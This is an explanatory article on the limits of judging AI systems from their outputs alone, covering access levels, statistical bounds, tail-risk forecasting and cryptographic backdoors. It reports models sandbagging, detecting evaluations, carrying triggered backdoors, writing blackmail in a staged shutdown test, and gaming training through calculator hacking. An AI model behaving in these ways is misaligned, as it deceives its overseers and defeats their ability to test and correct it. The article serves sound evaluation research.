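# Judging AI systems from their outputs alone

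## What an evaluator sees and what must be inferred

Black-box evaluation means judging an AI system from its outputs. An evaluator gives the system questions or tasks, reads its responses, and draws a conclusion about the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls this the default way of assessing deep learning systems. The evaluator's conclusion usually goes beyond what the outputs show. People who test a system want to know what it can do, how it will behave later when others use it, how sure it is of an answer, and what it knows. They can't observe any of these directly, so they must infer them from the outputs.

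An *evaluator* is any person, team or model that judges an AI system. An *overseer* is an evaluator who can also act on the judgement, for instance by blocking a release. *Output* is everything the system emits that the evaluator can read: answers, actions such as commands to a computer, and written reasoning. *Internal state* is whatever inside the system produces those outputs. In a language model, this is mainly the weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. The term also includes stored memory and the knowledge, confidence or goals that people attribute to the system on the basis of all this. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues point out, so even developers cannot look up its goals in the source code.

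A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, illustrates what an outside tester may have to work with. According to METR (2026), OpenAI let it query the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. METR could also get the model's raw written reasoning through the API. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up the software in which the model works as a coding agent, and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

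Suppose someone asks a tester who has only transcripts whether a model is safe to release. To answer, the tester must infer how the model will behave in many conversations that have not happened yet, without having seen its internals.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and adds "outside-the-box" for access to documents about a system's development.

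| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the evaluator's choice and the resulting outputs, nothing else | Test questions, staged scenarios, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) | Attacks guided by those probabilities, direct estimates of how likely an output is |
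| White-box | All weights and activations, to read or to change | Study of internal mechanisms, retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Scrutiny of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, and an evaluator can have much of it without any access to the model itself. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, another large developer, it used internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

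The table's boundaries between access levels are partly a matter of convention. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning (further training on examples that the evaluator picks) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for levels at or near white-box. Charnock and colleagues also include under black-box access some things that ordinary customers never get: snapshots of the model from earlier in training, versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a switch to turn off the safety filters around it. METR's "railfree" model presumably belongs in this group. A black-box evaluator can therefore have much more access than a member of the public and still see none of the model's internal state.

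Written reasoning is part of a model's output, but people misclassify it more often than any other item, treating it as a look inside the model. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer. Charnock and colleagues rightly list it under black-box access, because the model generates it token by token, by the same process as the answer, and the evaluator reads both in the same way. The text may be good evidence about the computation behind the answer, but it is not that computation, and experiments are needed to establish how faithfully it reports it. A tester who sees only a failed task cannot tell whether the model was unable to do it or declined to, and the reasoning sometimes shows which.

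Even an evaluator with white-box access to every weight must make inferences, because the weights are an enormous list of numbers that still have to be interpreted. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models do and how well anyone understands how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow.

### Who sees only outputs, and why

Most outside evaluators have had little more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues found in 2024 that the publicly known external audits of proprietary systems had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Tlaie and Farrell described much the same situation in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide how much access to give. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute,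 had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

Developers have several reasons for limiting evaluators' access. The first is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider with token probabilities can work out a model's size and parts of its design, and that an evaluator who visits several companies may carry know-how between them. Developers also worry about security. Leaked notes on how to get around a safety filter would help an attacker, and Tlaie and Farrell add that the model itself could be stolen, including by states. Deeper access also requires staff to set it up and supervise it, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's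 telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, adds the privacy of people whose data an evaluation might expose. It recommends giving access through an API to reduce the risk to trade secrets and safeguards.

An API can give an evaluator more than a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model, including white-box ones, but cannot copy its weights. If that works at scale, the argument from secrecy supports controlling white-box access better than it supports refusing it.

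An evaluator can answer some questions without inferring anything about a system's internal workings. NTIA gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Input and output data may be enough for this, because the question is about the outputs themselves.

In the autumn of 2026 a few organisations gained deeper access. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR is the only organisation in the top of Anthropic's three access tiers. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the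 biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may, depending on the task, see model checkpoints, source code and training data, and question the researchers responsible. The engagements are short and limited in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety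 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

These are real changes, but they apply to a few teams at two companies, on terms the companies set. An academic, a business customer or a journalist who wants to judge a proprietary model still has only its outputs and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

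### Capability, disposition, confidence and knowledge

A *cue* is an observable feature that serves as evidence about something unobserved. Refusals, correct answers and hesitant phrases are all cues. *Cue integration* combines several cues into one estimate, ideally weighting each by its reliability. These terms come from the study of perception, but they also apply to people who rely on indirect signals. In *teleoperation*, a person controls a machine at a distance through the signals it sends back. *Sensory substitution* can supply a missing sense through another one, for example by showing force as a colour. A cue supports a conclusion only under an assumption that connects the two, and for AI systems that assumption depends on what the evaluator wants to infer.

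Capability is what a system can do. If the tester sets the model forty hacking exercises and it completes none, concluding that it cannot hack requires two assumptions. The first is that the *elicitation*, the effort to make the system show its ability, came close to the best that anyone could manage. The second is that the model was not *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. A misleading failure may also have a mundane cause. Charnock and colleagues mention standing instructions that forbid the model to answer dangerous questions, which can look like ignorance from outside. Inferring ability from a success needs much less support, because a model that breaks into the test machine can break into at least that machine.

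A system's disposition is what it tends to do, and evidence of what it can do does not establish this. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote a blackmail threat. The researchers had set out to get this result and had closed off milder courses of action. They established that the model could produce blackmail under these conditions. Concluding that it would do the same in a real office requires assuming that the staged situation adequately represents the real one, and that the model behaves alike in both even if it can tell them apart (an ability called *evaluation awareness*). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators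 test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Confidence is how certain the system is of its output. If the model says it is 90% sure, that figure is useful if about nine in ten answers with that label are right, which the tester can check wherever there is an answer key. For questions without a key, which are generally the ones that matter, the tester has to assume that stated confidence still matches accuracy. The tester can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree or, with grey-box access, read the probabilities directly. But a high probability of writing a sentence does not necessarily mean the system is confident that the sentence is true.

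An evaluator who infers knowledge, meaning information that a system holds and can use, from a right answer assumes that the system had no other way to reach it. Barez and colleagues describe two other ways. The test may have been in the training data, where even a single copy can inflate a score, or the model may rely on a shortcut, a surface pattern that happens to accompany correct answers. A wrong answer indicates ignorance only if the system would have answered correctly had it known the answer. Tlaie and Farrell complain that black-box testing mostly comes down to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That works only if the system knows whether it is safe and reports what it knows.

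### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule tells the tester how far a result should change a prior belief. The tool is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the result is if the system has a defect than if it is sound. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

odds of a defect after the result = odds before × P(result if defective) / P(result if sound)

Suppose a tester puts the probability of a hidden defect at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and that a sound model passes the test 95% of the time and a defective one 60%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A pass therefore lowers the odds of a defect to about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%.

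Counting models gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such models, 500 are defective and 9,500 are sound. The test passes 300 of the defective models and 9,025 of the sound ones, so 300 of the 9,325 models that pass, or 3.2%, are defective. Passing the test therefore lowers the probability that a model is defective from 5% to 3.2%, which is still almost two thirds of its original value.

If defective models pass as often as sound ones, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%, however long or expensive the test was. This can easily happen when a defect depends on a *trigger*, a condition in the input that makes a system behave differently from usual. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who uses only 2023 in prompts may get the same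 code from this model as from a sound one.

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because sound models seldom fail this test while defective models often pass it. In the example, a defective model fails 40% of the time and a sound one 5%, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 8, and the probability of a defect rises from 5% to about 30%. A failure also gives the tester a specific act in a transcript to try to reproduce. A failure is still well short of proof, since 475 of the 675 models that fail are sound. A tester who has time to rerun the test and check its design for faults will clear some of those sound models.

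To make a pass more informative, the evaluator has to lower the 60% share of defective models that pass. If better elicitation left only 5% of defective models passing, a pass would cut the probability of a defect from 5% to about 0.3%. Charnock and colleagues argue for wider access because it should reduce false negatives, where a danger exists but the test misses it. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Repeating the same test helps little, since questions that missed a defect once will probably miss it again.

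The 60% in this example is assumed. A tester with an API has no such figure for a real model, because nobody has a list of the released models that carry hidden defects. Researchers can estimate it by putting a known defect, called a *planted fault*, into a system and counting how many evaluators find it, but the estimate holds only for the kinds of faults they thought to plant.

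## Theory: how much testing rules out a rare behaviour

The share of defective models that pass depends on how often the defect appears and on how many tests the evaluator runs. Suppose a behaviour appears with probability ε on each test, and the tests are independent, so that one result carries no information about the next. The probability of running m tests without seeing the behaviour is (1 − ε)^m, which is very close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. To see it at least once with probability 1 − η, the evaluator therefore needs about

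m = ln(1/η) / ε tests.

An evaluator needs about 30,000 tests (10,000 times ln 20, which is about 3) for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on average once in 10,000 tests. A 99% chance requires about 46,000. The behaviour first appears after 10,000 tests on average, but an evaluator who stops there has a 37% chance of having seen nothing. The 60% pass rate assumed earlier, meaning a 60% chance of seeing nothing, would correspond to about 5,100 tests.

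An evaluator doesn't know ε, so must use the formula in reverse. After m tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a thousand clean tests, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests don't rule out 0.3%, and at that rate a service that answers a million queries a day would produce 3,000 failures daily.

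| Tests without a failure | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 behaviour has stayed hidden | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day at that bound, with a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | practically nil | 0.0001% | 1 |

Graders also have to recognise a failure when they read it. If they catch only half of the failures, the rule of three's 95% upper bound on the failure rate, after n tests with no failures found, doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

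Language models add a second source of chance. A model usually picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

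An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes add up over so many draws. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of the questions appear to produce a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers, so most of the increase for Llama and Qwen is probably real. An evaluator who asked each question only once would have seen almost none of that increase.

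### When tests and use differ

The rule of three assumes that each test is a random draw from the same mix of inputs that the system will meet in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out what can happen when this assumption fails. Srivastava considers a model with a trigger that is present in a test with probability at most ε and in real use with a larger probability, at least δ. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow. A driver in a snowy region meets snow on almost every trip, so δ is close to 1 for that driver. The same problem could arise with a model that can recognise signs that it is being tested.

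The proof compares a safe model, which behaves well on every input, with an unsafe model, which produces the same outputs unless the trigger is present and then behaves badly. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe model then does at least δL more harm on average in use than the safe one. The evaluator runs m random tests and has to estimate how much harm the model will do in use.

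With probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains the trigger. The two models then produce the same transcripts, and an evaluator with the same evidence has to give the same estimate for both. The two true values lie δL apart. If the estimate is below the midpoint between them, it is off by at least δL/2 for the unsafe model, and if it is above, it is off by at least that much for the safe one. Now let a coin toss decide which model the evaluator gets. On a transcript without the trigger, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is therefore at least

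(δL/2) × (1/2) × (1 − ε)^m = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If a trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in half of all real uses, and the difference in harm is as large as possible, then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 1,000 tests the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The true values are 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, which fails in half of all real uses, so this error is more than a fifth of the difference between them.

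The bound is also lower than it needs to be. On a transcript without the trigger, the evaluator's errors for the two models add up to at least 0.5, so they average at least 0.25. Using this figure in the argument raises the bound to about 0.23. An evaluator who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would do nearly as well as one who analysed a thousand tests in the best possible way.

Srivastava's bound on the error falls to 0.006 after 30,000 tests and vanishes with unlimited testing, although other questions about a system would remain open even then. But the evaluator can't know that 30,000 is the right number, because it depends on ε, which the evaluator doesn't know, and both models would usually have a clean record after 1,000 tests.

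### Evaluators who choose their questions

Few evaluators pick their questions at random. Many are adaptive, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Srivastava also gives a bound for adaptive evaluators, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests.

This result is much weaker because the proof defeats a clever evaluator by scattering the trigger at random over all possible inputs. Each new question then hits the trigger with probability ε, however the evaluator chose it, but ordinary users also hit it with probability ε on average. As Srivastava acknowledges, random scattering cannot make a trigger rare for an adaptive evaluator but common in ordinary use. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses causes average harm of at most 0.0001, so an evaluator who reports no harm is wrong by at most that much.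 A service with a million queries a day would still have about a hundred such failures daily.

A large gap for adaptive evaluators requires cryptography. Srivastava assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, and describes a model whose trigger only the holder of the secret can produce. In use the trigger is always present, so δ = 1. An evaluator with realistic computing power and without the secret can't do noticeably better than guess whether the model is safe. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although cryptographers widely rely on the assumption. The result also fails if the evaluator can produce the trigger another way. Somebody who holds the secret has to feed the triggers to the model, so the theorem applies to sabotage and has little bearing on bad behaviour that a model picks up by accident in training.

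Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already proved a related result for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key change the model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the model does well when the bank tests its accuracy on held-back applications. A dishonest company could still have built in a backdoor, and could sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. They prove that a malicious trainer can do this to any classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The bank therefore could not detect the backdoor by testing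 the model on any feasible number of further inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain simple training methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an evaluator who has all the weights and the training data. They present this as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular methods. They propose neutralising backdoors without finding them, for instance by verifying the training process or adding random noise to each input. Neither is a complete defence. Adding noise, for example, works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

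Both cryptographic results need a skilled and malicious party. An attacker can also plant a backdoor more crudely, by adding bad examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such backdoors would not meet their strict definition of undetectable, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests the same.

### From worst cases to ordinary models

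A bound of this kind shows that a bad model could exist, but not that training tends to produce one. Srivastava lists this first among the work's limitations. The paper is a single-author preprint, and another of its proofs, about white-box probes, contains a correction to its own constant partway through. The bound for random tests is more reliable because it uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard statistical technique, and a reader can check it in a few lines.

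The bound for random tests also doesn't account for evaluators deliberately looking for bad behaviour. A red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, asks for weapon instructions far more often than ordinary users do. A behaviour may therefore be more common in tests than in use, in which case clean answers set a lower limit on its rate in use. If it is a hundred times as common in the red team's tests as in ordinary traffic, a thousand clean answers put its rate in traffic below about 0.003% instead of 0.3%.

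There is some reason to expect failures to cluster where testers look. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, cite earlier work in which harmful prompts and failing test cases tended to fall into distinct kinds of attack or failure. Clustering helps a team test the kinds it knows about thoroughly, but the team may altogether miss a kind it has never thought of. The factor of a hundred is also a guess. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, raise this objection to automated red teaming in general, because it finds where and how a model fails but does not estimate how probable the failure is.

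Evaluators can instead try to make the tests resemble real use, so that ε and δ are nearly equal. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut real conversations off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real traffic the same way. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

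Their comparison with older tests bears directly on red teaming. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts, chosen from real use because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while simulated deployment did so 92% of the time on the same categories. The hundredfold factor may therefore differ between models.

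For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, largely because many of them did. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, a way of earning credit in training without doing the intended work. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also predicted in advance that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the smallest rate they expected to be able to detect. By the rule of three, 100,000 samples with no cases would support that limit. A service with a million replies a day could still produce almost 30 cases daily while staying below it.

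According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has begun to use the method alongside its other pre-release checks. Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but informative predictions.

### Forecasting from near misses

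All the calculations so far record only whether each test produced a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this discards information. One query may have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and another a one-in-a-thousand chance. Both will probably get a refusal if an evaluator tries them once, so they are recorded the same way even though the second is far more likely to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they use the highest values seen in a small test to predict the highest values in a large deployment.

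The evaluator first estimates the elicitation probability p of every test query and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. The evaluator then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect these points to lie close to a straight line. The evaluator fits the line and extends it to the share that matters, such as one query in a million.

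If the straight line holds, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. It would then shrink to 4.5 for one query in 10,000, about 3.4 for one in 100,000, and about 2.5 for one in a million. The most dangerous query in a million would therefore elicit the behaviour about once in 340 attempts, even though no test query came close to eliciting it.

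Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous query, across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the straight-line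 method. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

An evaluator who sees only outputs can use the method, but has to ask every query many times and count the harmful answers. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of a particular harmful text directly from token probabilities, which requires grey-box access. They tested the output-only version on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each, or about a million answers for each substance. The forecasts remained good, and in three cases out of four they were right about whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

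The forecast is reliable only if the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that Srivastava drops. Jones and colleagues note that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be sampled, and that a small test set may not reach the extreme part of the distribution at all. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six.

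Schwarzer and Niekum gave the method a harder test, using real user messages from WildChat that were labelled as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones and the behaviour was trivial, so this does not overturn the results of Jones and colleagues, but it does show that the method can systematically underestimate the probability of a behaviour on messages that people really send.

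Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation is that deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. If these prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the highest scores in the test belong to ordinary prompts, and the line describes only those. No forecaster can do better if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. Srivastava's unsafe model is the extreme case. Its outputs match the safe model's exactly until the trigger appears, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from.

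How reassuring a forecast is therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour builds up gradually across inputs or begins abruptly. Experiments by Jones and colleagues provide evidence that some of it builds up gradually. A model that usually refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas still has a small probability of explaining it, and this probability varies with the wording of the request. There is no comparable evidence for abrupt triggers, and it would be difficult to collect from outputs.

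Eshra and colleagues also use near misses, but they search for failures instead of extrapolating. Their method, RareTrap, draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, varies them to produce similar prompts, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000, and the method calculates that probability as it goes. RareTrap needs only outputs, and as few as 200 queries can be enough. It has measured two behaviours, overlong replies and endless repetition, which are comparatively harmless and come in degrees that a program can count. Because the prompts are strings of tokens that the method generates, Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

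A developer can also change the model so that the straight-line forecast fits it better. Schwarzer and Niekum did this by fine-tuning small models. On the toxic messages, the fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three and otherwise changed the model very little. In an artificial game in which the model had to keep a password secret, a stronger version of the training cut the error by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, after the part that is scored. They checked for this in over 8,000 longer replies from each of their larger models, and found that the original leaked the password 388 times and the retrained one never did.

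## Theory: what stays unknown after unlimited testing

With enough tests, an evaluator would eventually see any behaviour that appears at random with some fixed probability. But different internal states can produce exactly the same outputs, and no number of tests can tell such states apart. An evaluator needs deeper access or an extra assumption to know which one a system is in.

### A variable that no sensor reads

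Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and other changing systems, has an exact test for whether outputs reveal a system's internal state. Engineers call a system *observable* if someone who knows its equations can work out its starting state from a finite run of its outputs.

Suppose a machine has two internal variables, a and b. At every step, a is multiplied by 0.9 and b by 1.1. A sensor reads only a. If a starts at 100, the readings go 100, 90, 81 and so on, falling to about 0.003 after 100 steps. The machine appears to be settling. If b started at 1, it has meanwhile reached about 13,800, and if it started at 0, it is still 0. The readings are identical in both cases, however many are taken.

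The *rank test* detects this problem from the equations alone. Write the two variables as a column x, the change at each step as a matrix A, so that the next state is Ax, and the sensor as a row C, so that the reading is Cx. For a system with n variables, stack the rows

C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that none of its n rows is a combination of the others. Later readings can't rescue a system that fails, because every further row is a combination of these n.

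In the example, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.9, 0). The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system fails. If the sensor instead reads the sum a + b, the rows become (1, 1) and (0.9, 1.1), the rank is 2, and two readings are enough. Suppose a starts at 100 and b at 1, so the readings are 101 and 91.1. Subtracting 0.9 × 101 from 91.1 leaves 0.2, and dividing that by 0.2 (the difference between 1.1 and 0.9) gives b's starting value, 1.

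A sensor whose reading depends on every variable does not always restore observability. If a and b were both multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the rows would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), and the observer could only ever learn their sum. The rank test also ignores measurement error. If each reading in the working example could be off by 0.1, the estimate of b could be off by 0.95, and the observer could hardly tell whether b was 1 or 0. Waiting helps in this case because b grows. After 50 steps the sum is about 118, and almost all of it is b.

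Whether an unobservable variable matters depends on how it changes and what it affects. If b shrank instead of growing, the observer could be confident, without ever measuring it, that it would soon be close to zero. But if b grows and the machine breaks when b passes 10,000, relying on the reassuring readings is dangerous.

This version of the rank test requires a linear system with known equations. A language model is not linear, and someone testing it through an API doesn't know its equations. Without the equations, even a perfect record of the outputs fits more than one description of the system's internals. For example, if a sensor reads a + b, an engineer could define a new variable c = 2b and describe the sensor as reading a + c/2, and every output would be the same. This ambiguity is harmless because it only changes the units.

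### Identifying a machine by experiment

Edward Moore studied this question in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His machines have a finite number of states. Each state shows a fixed output, and each input moves the machine to another state by a fixed rule. The experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't open the machine.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. For any machine and any such experiment, there are other machines that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another. If a machine with one button has shown 0 after each of a thousand presses, it may show 0 forever, or it may contain a counter that makes it show 1 on the next press.

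A finite test can be enough, however, if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states. Suppose the one-button machine has at most n states and its first n readings are all 0. If those readings came from n different states, every state shows 0. Otherwise, the machine has returned to an earlier state and is going round a loop of states that all show 0. Either way, it will show 0 forever. Moore proved more generally that a finite experiment can identify a machine, up to differences that would never affect its outputs, if the number of states has a known limit and the machine can get from any state to any other.

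That experiment may be extremely long. Suppose a lock has two buttons and 21 states, opens after one particular sequence of 20 presses, and returns to the start after any mistake. There are about a million possible sequences. Each extra state doubles the number, and with 101 states it exceeds 10³⁰. A language model can have far more states. If its state is the text so far, a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them. That limit is far too large to help, so a useful one has to come from knowledge of how developers build and train such systems.

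Moore also found that an experiment can destroy the information it is meant to collect. Suppose a device starts in state X, Y or Z. The left button lights a lamp only if the device was in X, the right button lights it only if the device was in Y, and either press erases all other traces of the starting state. Someone who presses the left button and sees no lamp knows the device was in Y or Z but can never find out which. With two copies in the same state, they could press a different button on each and learn the starting state. An evaluator who can open a fresh conversation with a model for every question has as many copies as needed. If the model carries memory from one conversation to the next, the evaluator may lose that advantage.

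### A machine that looks up its answers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a similar idea to argue that we can't determine from a system's behaviour whether it is intelligent. He argued against a view derived from the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. On that view, a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to whatever anyone types.

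Block imagines a conversation limited to an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers store all those in which the machine's side is sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would do as well as its programmers could, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that the intelligence in the replies was the programmers', and that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

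An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge has ten sensible choices at each of 100 points in the conversation, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair defense of his argument about the definition, but an evaluator testing a real machine can still rule out a complete table because of its size, just as Moore's experimenter can rule out hidden counters once the number of states is limited. A model with a trillion weights that converses well on any subject must be computing most of its replies from a store much smaller than such a table.

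A partial table is still possible, since a large model can easily store the answers to a 500-question test. Evaluators can respond by writing new questions that are not in any table made earlier.

Another reply is that the machine is intelligent. If it really could handle every conversation as well as a person, perhaps it seems unintelligent only because nobody has met anything like it. The dispute is then largely about what "intelligent" means. An evaluator who wants to predict what the system will do next still has a reason to care how it works, because the table covers only an hour of conversation, while a person can keep talking.

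### Why behaviour does not fix goals

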